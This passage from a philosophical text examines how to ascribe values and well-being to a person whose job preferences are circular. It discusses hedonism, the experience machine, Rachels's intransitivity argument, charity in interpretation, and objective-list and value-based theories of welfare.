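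The case would be harder if someone cared about the memory itself. A patient might accept two more minutes of mild pain to dread the next examination less, and hedonism could support this if the dread would last for weeks. Kahneman and colleagues note that most patients would probably refuse the extension if a doctor described it, but would choose it again if they had experienced both versions. They leave open which preference should count. *More pain or less?* (Broome 1996) treats this as a moral problem for doctors, while *Preferring more pain to less* (Perrett 1999) argues that the experiments raise no serious dilemma. Measurements of pain won't settle whether a person should care only about pain. *Back to Bentham?*, by Kahneman and his co-authors, says that treating experienced utility as the right standard for a given outcome requires a separate value judgement, and that it is not the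 right standard for every outcome.

### The experience machine and Freud's last illness

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against the view that only pleasure is good for you in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. While floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You could plan a lifetime of such experiences in advance, and once inside you would think it was all really happening. If only pleasure is good for you, you should plug in as long as the machine would give you more pleasure than your life will. Many people would refuse. Nozick thought that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

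A sincere refusal to plug into the experience machine is strong evidence against the claim that people pursue only pleasure. Some people might refuse because they worry that the machine will break down, or because they find the thought of the tank unpleasant now, but someone can set these worries aside and still refuse because she wants to raise her actual children. Reversing the case weakens the argument. If you learned that you had been in the machine all along, and that your real life was quite different, you might prefer to stay, so people who refuse to plug in may just be attached to the life they know. But someone who would stay for the sake of the friends she believes she has there isn't obviously choosing for the sake of pleasure either.

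The refusal is weaker evidence against the claim that only pleasure is good *for* a person, because people also want things that don't benefit them. A hedonist can say that someone who refuses the machine gives up some of her own good for the truth, much as a parent gives up sleep for a child. That may save hedonism as a theory of welfare, but an interpreter who wants to know what she values would still be wrong to rank the machine first.

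Parfit's example of Freud concerns only what goes on in someone's mind. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers despite great pain, because he would rather think clearly in torment than be confused and euphoric. If we rank his options by pleasure, we must say that the drugs would have been better for him, and that he either did not know this or did not care.

A hedonist could reply that Freud enjoyed thinking, and that this enjoyment outweighed the pain. Perhaps it did, but our only evidence is that he refused the drugs, and if we infer pleasure from people's choices, we can't also use it to judge whether those choices were mistaken. Parfit considered a different reply, preference-hedonism, which agrees that only experiences matter to how well a life goes but ranks them by which ones the person prefers when he compares them. Freud preferred thinking clearly in pain to being drugged,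 so on this view it was the better state for him.

### If pleasure depends on desire

Preference-hedonism accounts for Freud's case by relying on preferences again. Suppose Nora compares her three trial days purely as experiences. She might prefer the hospital day to the school day because it was more absorbing, the school day to the bank day because it was livelier, and the bank day to the hospital day because it was less tiring. Her preferences among experiences would then be as circular as her choices among jobs, and would not yield a ranking of the three days.

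Parfit also connected pleasure with preference because pleasures have so little else in common. Quenching a thirst, for example, feels nothing like solving a puzzle. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, concludes that pleasure is a kind of satisfied desire. On his view, a person has a pleasure when she wants something for its own sake while believing that she is getting it, and a displeasure when she believes that she isn't. The amount of pleasure or displeasure equals the strength of the desire, and her welfare is her total pleasure minus her total displeasure over her life. Heathwood argues that the best versions of hedonism and the desire theory are therefore the same theory.

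This theory handles conflicting desires better than preference-hedonism does. Suppose that on her day at the hospital Nora wants to be helping patients, with strength 6, and believes that she is. She also wants to be asleep, with strength 4, and knows that she isn't. At that moment, the day is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Although the two desires conflict, they add up to a single number, and ranking options by such numbers cannot produce a cycle. Only the desires she has during the day count, so it doesn't matter which job she was comparing the hospital with when she made her choice.

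The strengths are hard to measure. If an interpreter measures them by what Nora prefers to what, he has no numbers to add, because her preferences are circular. If he measures them by how pleased she is, he must be able to recognise pleasure before he knows what she wants. Heathwood's theory also doesn't help with the experience machine, because someone in it believes she is getting what she wants. And it conflicts with Parfit's example of the addict, who satisfies a strong craving every morning without any pleasure. On Heathwood's account, an addict who wants the injection for its own sake and knows that she is getting it does get strong pleasure. We could accept that and still doubt that the injections make her life better.

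A hedonist can avoid these problems by holding that pleasantness is part of how an experience feels, whether or not anyone wants the experience. In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels defends this view and thinks that every pleasure is good in itself and every displeasure bad. But he also argues that "better than" is not transitive, even when we compare only pains.

### Nine headaches

Besides the earlier series of pains, which runs from torture to a mosquito bite, Rachels has an example on a human scale. In it there are nine headaches, each somewhat less painful than the one before and about twice as long. The first is an excruciating migraine that lasts five minutes. The others last 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, then 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The last is so mild that each moment of it is only slightly worse than being unconscious.

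Rachels thinks each headache in the series is worse than the one before, because doubling a pain's length outweighs a moderate drop in its intensity. But he thinks the day of mild pain is not worse than the five-minute migraine, and says that most of the migraine sufferers he has asked would prefer the mild day. He asks us to suppose that anyone with a shorter headache spends the rest of the day unconscious, so that nobody can choose the migraine just to get back to normal life sooner. If he is right on both points, "worse than" is not transitive.

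The adding rule does not allow this combination. The last headache is 1,440/5 = 288 times as long as the first, so its total is smaller only if its pain counts for less than 1/288 as much per minute. Over the eight steps between them, the pain per minute would have to fall by slightly more than half per step on average, so at least one step would not make things worse. Someone who adds up pain must therefore either reject one of the eight steps or accept that a day of barely noticeable pain is worse than five minutes of agony.

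Rachels brings out what is at stake with a longer series, in which the first pain is a year of agony and the last is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. These three claims cannot all be true:

1. Three seconds of agony are less bad than a million years of mild pain.
2. A long pain's badness is the total badness of its parts, provided that no part is shorter than three seconds.
3. The last pain in the series is not worse than the first.

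A year contains about 10.5 million three-second periods. (Rachels says 10 billion, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The first two claims imply that about 10¹³ years of mild pain would be worse than the year of agony, and that 10⁵⁰ years would be far worse. Rachels keeps the third claim because thoughtful people overwhelmingly accept it. He keeps the second, or a version of it about reasons, because how a long pain feels consists in how its parts feel. He gives up the first because he finds it impossible to judge directly.

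The objection that our judgements about 10⁵⁰ years are worthless, because we can't imagine so long a time, doesn't apply to the headaches. One could reasonably suspect that the migraine sufferers neglected how long a day is, since people in the cold-water experiments gave little weight to length when they evaluated pain. But they did this mainly when judging from memory, and they attended to length when it was put in front of them, as it was for the migraine sufferers. The headaches also resemble Tversky's gambles, where small differences between neighbours added up to a large one between the ends. Someone who thinks, as most of his students did, that preferences should be transitive will conclude that at least one of the nine comparisons is wrong, though she can't tell from this which one.

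Rachels denies that an agent who agrees with him would fall victim to a money pump, because when all the options are available she can keep the one she has, even though another is better. He allows that there may be special reasons to avoid the most intense pain, but thinks that in these cases she often can't justify her choice on the grounds that it leads to the best outcome. If he is right, even a perfect record of someone's feelings would not always give us an ordering. The problem seems unlikely to affect Nora's trial days, because they were about equally long and her scores are close together, whereas Rachels's argument requires a trade between great intensity and great length.

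### Adding feelings to the evidence

Even if hedonism fails as an account of what people want or what is good for them, their feelings may still be evidence of what they value. *Affect, desire and interpretation* (Williams 2023) builds this idea into a theory of interpretation like Lewis's. In an earlier version of the theory, the correct interpretation of a person was the one that best made sense of how she was disposed to act, given her evidence. Williams came to think that this version left out her feelings.

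He imagines two men, Bob and Bob*, who have led lives as similar as possible and would make the same choices in every situation. Bob hates almost everything, and chooses whatever he hates least. Bob* loves almost everything, and chooses what he loves most. Their utilities might be:

| | Running | Walking | Watching television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Bob* | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Each of Bob*'s numbers is 10 higher than Bob's. Adding the same amount to every outcome raises the expected utility of every option by that amount, so the two men also make the same choices between gambles. An interpreter who looks only at choices and evidence can't tell them apart. An interpreter who also asks which desires would be reasonable would wrongly give them the same desires, because the same things are worth wanting for both.

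The men do differ in how they feel, so Williams adds felt pleasure and displeasure to the interpreter's evidence. Following the philosopher Eden Lin, he treats pleasure as a separate feeling that arises in response to a sensation or a belief. So a hot bath and a hot chilli can both be pleasant without feeling alike, and one person can enjoy the burn of a chilli that another hates. He also assumes that everyone's feelings lie on the same scale, much as we might assume that people see the same range of colours. Bob and Bob* can be compared only if this is true, and Williams doesn't try to prove it.

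The interpreter then needs a rule that connects feelings with desires. Williams proposes that rationality requires that, if a person feels pleasure at believing something, she wants that thing for its own sake, as strongly as she feels the pleasure. The same goes for displeasure and not wanting. This is a requirement of structural rationality because it concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Bob* feels delight when he believes he is out running. Hating running would not fit that delight, so the better interpretation is that he loves it. Williams gives this kind of coherence priority over whether the resulting desires are reasonable.

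Adam Pautz had suggested that feelings support desires as perceptions support beliefs, so that feeling pleasure at something is a reason to want it. Williams's rule doesn't include this claim. Williams objects that people often feel bad about things they want, such as honest criticism of their work. The right response is to let go of the bad feeling and keep the desire. Likewise, someone who enjoys the suffering of others has no reason to start wanting them to suffer. Under Williams's rule, both cases are mismatches between feeling and desire, but the rule doesn't specify which of the two should change.

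An interpreter also has to find out which belief a feeling responds to. A commander who sees a red flag over a castle is delighted because he takes it to mean that his troops have won, not because he cares about flags. A monarch who learns that a beloved general has died saving the kingdom may be sad about the death and glad that the kingdom was saved, and both feelings are evidence of what the monarch wants.

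People's feelings do not always match their efforts. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but gets far angrier when someone pushes in front of her in a queue. This may be partly because anger is a more agitated feeling than dread of a distant disaster, without being much more unpleasant. Williams thinks any remaining mismatch is irrational, though common. This is plausible, because what Sally does with her life is better evidence of what she values than a moment's anger. But it also means that an interpreter cannot infer desires from feelings alone.

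The proposal solves a problem about people who choose consistently. To apply it to Nora, we would first have to ask what she was enjoying at the bank. If she was enjoying the company of an old friend who happened to be there that day, her score of 7 is little evidence about the job. Suppose instead that each score reflects how much she would enjoy that job every day. Three orderings reverse only one of her usual choices. The first, hospital, school, bank, is the opposite of her enjoyment for every pair of jobs. The other two, school, bank, hospital and bank, hospital, school, each differ from it on one pair. Her feelings would therefore be evidence against the ordering closest to her choices, but they would not help us choose between the other two.

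We could break the tie by counting choices again, which favours the order bank, hospital, school. But Williams doesn't say how many contradicted choices would outweigh a mismatch between feeling and desire. It also doesn't follow from his rule that her enjoyment is right. Nora wishes she preferred the school, so she may regard her pleasure at the bank as out of proportion to what matters, much as Sally might regard her anger in the queue.

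## Letting what is good guide the ascription of values

Nora's pleasure at the bank can be out of proportion to what matters only if some jobs are more worth wanting than others. Some philosophers think that an interpreter should use judgements about which things are worth wanting to work out what she values. If her conduct fits several orderings, they think he should ascribe the one closest to what is worth wanting. This is charity about substantive rationality, whereas most of the charity discussed so far was about whether her attitudes are coherent.

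### What people can intelligibly want

The mildest version of the idea comes from Lewis, who held that common sense limits which basic desires a person can have. In a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", an example he took from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The word "bedrock" matters because we can make sense of a geologist who wants a saucer of mud to test it, but not of someone who wants the mud for its own sake.

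Elliott compares such limits to the zero and the unit of a temperature scale, which we have to choose before we can put a number on any temperature. As principles of humanity, these limits mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. But they don't break Nora's tie, because nursing, teaching and banking are all intelligible things to want, in any order of preference.

Davidson argued that an interpreter must share many of an agent's values. We find out what someone's beliefs are about by looking at what causes them, and he thought the same is true of their values. If the same things affect both of us, I have to start by assuming they make you think and want roughly what they make me think and want. I learn what you mean by "good" from what you apply the word to, and if you applied it only to things I think are bad, I should doubt that you mean good by it. We can still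 disagree, but we must agree on enough "to give point to our differences". To disagree about whether the school job is better than the bank job, we need some shared idea of what makes a job good.

This argument is more convincing about what our attitudes concern than about how we rank those things. Two people can recognise the same chilli as the cause of their reactions even though one loves it and the other hates it. Davidson could plausibly reply that we understand this difference only because the two agree about so much else. But an interpreter could share nearly all of Nora's values and still not know which job she values most.

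The philosopher S. L. Hurley argued in *Natural Reasons* (1989) that without limits on what people can prefer, we could not ascribe definite preferences to anyone. Like Broome, she saw that we can remove any circle of preferences by drawing finer distinctions. *Making sense of reasons* (Beesley, 2011) describes her example of someone who prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, but one day takes a pear over an apple. If the colour of the apples doesn't explain this, we can distinguish apples in a shop that sells bananas from apples in a shop that doesn't.

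Hurley's solution was that only some distinctions are eligible to appear in people's preferences. The interpreter can't use the agent's preferences to determine which distinctions are eligible, because she doesn't yet know those preferences. Hurley also considered preferences between whole lives, in which we compare being one person, tastes included, with being another. If we set aside everything that makes people differ, perhaps everyone would rank these lives the same way. But someone with no tastes or concerns of her own would have no basis for caring about one difference between two lives rather than another.

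Hurley concluded that what is valuable limits the preferences we can ascribe to someone. Someone can prefer a long life unless she is in pain, because avoiding pain is worth something. It is much harder to ascribe the desire in Lewis's example, for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. But Hurley also thought that values depend on preferences, because what is good for a creature depends on its nature, which includes what creatures of its kind tend to choose. This need not be circular when we interpret one person, since what human beings generally choose can limit what we ascribe to Nora.

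For Nora's jobs, this allows the same splits as Broome's rule. Hurley's limits therefore rule out some ways of explaining the circle away, but they don't determine how to rank the jobs.

We could also accept these limits without thinking that they come from value. Hardly anyone has a preference for love over money that lapses on alternate Wednesdays, so we have reason enough not to ascribe one to a stranger. Beesley suggests that an eligible interpretation may simply be one that is more likely to be true. The two explanations lead to different ascriptions when people commonly want something that isn't worth wanting. Many drivers, for example, want revenge on someone who cuts in front of them. We will readily ascribe this desire to an angry driver if we go by what people are usually like, but will look for a better motive if we go by what is worth wanting. The first approach seems more likely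 to get the driver right.

### Making the agent as reasonable as possible

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams goes much further than Lewis. He holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that represents her as being as responsive to reasons as possible, given her evidence and how she is disposed to act. It should attribute to her beliefs that her evidence justifies and good reasons, including moral reasons, for what she does.

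The strength of an agent's desires matters as well as their order. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white. He would be unreasonable if this preference were as strong as his preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death. An interpretation that ascribed such preferences to him would therefore be worse than one that kept his desires in proportion, even if both fitted all his choices.

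Applied to Nora, the argument for this kind of interpretation runs as follows:

1. Nora values whatever the best interpretation of her says she values.
2. Her conduct, her evidence and the requirements of consistency leave several orderings open.
3. An interpretation makes better sense of a person the more it has her wanting what there is reason to want.
4. So, of the orderings left open, the one closest to what is worth wanting makes the best sense of Nora.
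5. So that ordering is what she values.

Someone who thinks that Nora's values are states of her brain, whatever an interpreter would make of them, will reject the first premise. The third premise is the most important, and the saucer of mud supports only part of it. The example suggests that we fail to make sense of someone if we can see nothing attractive in what she supposedly wants, but it doesn't show that the better of two intelligible desires makes more sense. We understand why someone takes a dull job for the money, and we wouldn't understand her better if we supposed that she sees a hidden worth in the work. A defender could reply that to understand an action is to see the reasons for it, so better reasons give more understanding. But people often act for poor reasons, and an explanation that replaces a poor reason with a good one may be false.

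Even if we accept the third premise, we still have to know how good the jobs are. Suppose the school job is the most worth wanting, then the hospital job, then the bank job, which is also the order Nora wishes she preferred. Williams suggests that if several interpretations are equally coherent, we should favour the one most similar to what an ideally rational person would want. Three orderings reverse only one of Nora's usual choices. Two of them, hospital-school-bank and school-bank-hospital, each differ from the ideal order on one pair of jobs. The third, bank-hospital-school, is the exact reverse of the ideal order, so Williams's suggestion eliminates it but leaves the other two tied.

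To break this tie, we need to know how much better one job is than another. If the school is worth 10, the hospital 9 and the bank 2, putting the hospital above the school is a small mistake and putting the bank above the hospital is a large one, so the closest ordering is hospital, school, bank. If the hospital is worth only 3, putting it above the school is the large mistake, and the closest ordering is school, bank, hospital.

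Williams mentions another version of his proposal, in which we can accept some incoherence if the person's desires become reasonable enough in return. We might then ascribe the ideal order, although it contradicts 18 of Nora's 30 choices and the order hospital, school, bank contradicts only 10. If we ignore the size of the gaps between the jobs, this would be right only if ranking one pair of jobs wrongly outweighed eight contradicted choices. Williams doesn't say how much a wrongly ranked pair should count.

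### Experiments on conflicted people

The third premise is partly a claim about how we understand one another, so we can compare it with how people actually ascribe values. Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder did this in "The Concept of Valuing", using stories about people with conflicting attitudes. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, discusses their results. Two of the stories are about men called George:

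| | First George | Second George |
|---|---|---|
| What he believes he ought to do | Favour his own race | Treat all races equally |
| What he feels drawn to do | Treat all races equally | Favour his own race |
| What he feels guilty about | Favouring his own race | Treating all races equally |
| Which desire he wishes he didn't have | The desire for equal treatment | The desire to favour his own race |

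The two men have the same pattern of attitudes, with equality and discrimination swapped. If valuing depended only on this pattern, people should have given matching answers about them. But on average, they said the first George values racial equality and the second does not value racial discrimination.

Another story is about Susan, who had a religious upbringing and became an atheist at college. She now thinks that premarital sex is acceptable and wants to sleep with her future husband, but she feels guilty and wishes she didn't. Knobe and Roedder gave this story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. The Bible group thought it good to refrain from premarital sex and said that Susan valued refraining. The people in the park thought refraining was neither good nor bad and did not say that she valued it.

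Knobe and Roedder concluded that our ordinary concept of valuing is partly moral. On their account, whether someone values a thing depends partly on whether the thing is good, although its goodness is neither necessary nor sufficient. Kauppinen accepts that we are more likely to say that people value something if we think it good, but attributes this to charitable interpretation. On his view, when a story leaves a person's attitudes in conflict, we imagine further attitudes that resolve the conflict, and we try to see the person as someone who loves the good.

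He compares the first George with Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck's friendship with Jim shapes what he notices, feels and does, while he learned his belief from other people. We can easily imagine the first George having had similar experiences. It is much harder to imagine what could have made the second George feel guilty about treating people equally, so we dismiss his guilt as a glitch. The two groups also imagine Susan differently. Members of the Bible group see her guilt as a deep conviction that her college friends have obscured, while the people in the park see it as left over from her childhood.

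If Knobe and Roedder are right, the two groups could agree about everything in Susan's mind and still disagree about whether she values refraining. On Kauppinen's explanation, they disagree about what is in her mind, and learning more about her should help settle the disagreement.

Kauppinen suggests testing his explanation by asking people about attitudes that the stories don't mention, such as whether George probably wants friends who share his interests regardless of their race. He predicts that people who say yes will be more likely to say that George values racial equality. But Knobe and Roedder could expect the same result, because anyone who had already decided that George values equality would probably infer that he wants such friends. A better test would be to state the missing attitudes in the stories, so that nobody has to imagine them, and see whether people still treat the two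 Georges differently.

People might also avoid saying that someone "values" discrimination because the word sounds like praise. Kauppinen doubts that this explains the results. He expects people would give the same answers even if the experimenters first reminded them that Hitler valued a world without Jews.

On either explanation, the experiments show how people ascribe values, not whether they are right to do so. The results matter more to a philosopher like Lewis, who thinks common sense defines what desires are, than to someone who thinks common sense may be biased.

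### Wickedness and disagreement

An interpreter who always looks for the good in people seems likely to miss their wickedness. Kauppinen replies that charity does not stop us from ascribing terrible values to Hitler, because all the evidence points to them. Charity matters when the evidence conflicts, as it does for the two Georges, but that is also when we could most easily be fooled. The second George may really value discrimination and have merely learned to profess equality. We might discover this from how he votes and whom he blames, or from his feelings, which Williams later added to the interpreter's evidence.

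A defender has to say that George has no hidden wickedness if nothing he would ever do or feel could reveal it. This follows from the first premise, since on that view nothing would make it true that he has wicked values. Some people will take this implication as a reason to reject the premise.

Eccentric people are less of a problem. Suppose Nora wants the bank job because she loves the noise of the coin-counting machine. An interpreter might at first credit her with a sensible interest in the pay. But if she would turn down a better-paid job at a bank without such a machine, he would have good reason to change his mind.

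Another worry is that the interpreter may not know what is good. On Williams's theory, this doesn't change which interpretation is correct, because that depends on what reasons there really are, not on what anyone believes about them. An interpreter who is wrong about what is worth wanting may be wrong about Nora, just as a doctor with a false theory of disease may be wrong about a patient. The theory could therefore still be true, but someone who is unsure what is worth wanting can't use it to find out what Nora values.

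Davidson replies to a similar charge by arguing that an interpreter who relies on his own standards does not distort the other person's mind, because we could call this a distortion only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like. His argument seems right about relying on one's own standards in general. It is less persuasive about the claim that Nora values the school most, because we can compare that claim with what she says and does.

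Kauppinen adds that basic moral knowledge is common. Almost everyone knows that it is wrong to kick a man on the ground, so we are usually right to assume that a stranger knows it. But this gives us no reason to think that Nora ranks jobs correctly, because people who agree that such a kick is wrong often disagree about whether it is better to be a teacher or a nurse.

The most serious objection is that the proposal turns disagreements about value into disagreements about minds. Suppose two friends agree about everything Nora thinks, feels and does, and about what she would do in other circumstances, but one thinks teaching is the best of the three jobs and the other thinks nursing is. On the strong version of the proposal, they may have to disagree about what Nora values, and they would have to settle that disagreement by arguing about which job is better.

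A defender could accept this and say that whoever is wrong about teaching is also wrong about Nora. But neither friend would learn anything about her from the argument, so it is more natural to say that the facts leave her values unsettled. The view is also dangerous in practice, since a friend who accepted the school job for Nora because he thought it best could claim that he was only giving her what she wanted.

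### What would be good for Nora

He could say instead that the school job would be better for her, whatever she values. Objective-list theories of well-being support this kind of claim, because they hold that certain things, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, make a person's life better even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. Nora's circular choices don't affect the result, because it doesn't depend on her attitudes. If the school offered more of everything on the list than the hospital, and the hospital more than the bank, the order would be school, hospital, bank. But if the school offered more friendship and the hospital more achievement, we would have to decide how much each is worth.

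In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) raises an objection that goes back to Peter Railton. It is hard to see how something could be good for a person in itself if it didn't appeal to her at all, even when she was rational and aware of it. Some philosophers therefore hold that the things on the list benefit her only if she also wants or enjoys them. Nora's attitudes then matter again, and the bank might come first because she enjoyed it most.

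Raibley objects that neither kind of theory explains what the things on the list have in common. If what they share is being worth pursuing regardless of what anyone cares about, we have to accept a kind of objective value that he finds doubtful. Williams needs similar facts about what there is reason to want, though Hurley tried to tie such facts to human nature. Raibley's complaint about unity seems weaker than Railton's objection, since several different things might simply be good for people.

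Raibley bases well-being on a person's own values. On the version he sets out first, a person benefits when she knowingly realises one of her values through her own activity, and is harmed when she fails. The more important the value is to her, the greater the benefit or harm. In his earlier paper, which discussed the diner who wants ketchup, Raibley says that a person values something when she has a favourable attitude towards it and identifies with that attitude over time. The attitude doesn't feel alien to her, she approves of having it, and she treats it as a reason to act. It also doesn't conflict with her other attitudes towards the same thing, including her wishes about what to want.

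By this standard, Nora may not value any of the three jobs above the others. She usually chooses the hospital over the school but wishes she preferred the school, so she doesn't fully identify with either attitude. Raibley briefly considers a person whose desires are "all in a jumble" and who has no wholehearted ones. He says she should get some for her own good. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle which job Nora should want.

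She may still have wholehearted values that are not about jobs. Suppose she values teaching children with importance 6, caring for patients with importance 5, and sleeping at night with importance 4. The school lets her teach and sleep, the hospital lets her care for patients but costs her sleep, and the bank only lets her sleep. If we ignore values that a job merely leaves unserved, the totals are

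school: 6 + 4 = 10
bank: 4
hospital: 5 − 4 = 1.

These totals can't form a circle, but they depend on numbers that her choices don't supply, and Raibley does not offer a full theory of how to weigh values.

Even on this approach, what is good for Nora can differ from what she values. Raibley also counts physical and emotional health as directly good for a person, because they help her keep realising her values. He discusses a parent who takes a second job to pay for a child's schooling. The parent values the child's education, but if working so much damages the parent's health or happiness, it is a genuine sacrifice. Nora might likewise value the hospital job most and take it for the sake of the patients, knowing that the nights would make her ill. That job might then be the worst of the three for her, even though she values it most.

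A person could even want her own life to go badly, perhaps because she thinks she deserves to suffer. Raibley points out that this causes trouble for a theory on which realising one's values is always good for one. Such a theory would count her success in making her life go badly as a benefit to her. Yet wanting to suffer does not seem paradoxical. An interpreter can say that she ranks the outcomes that are worst for her highest.
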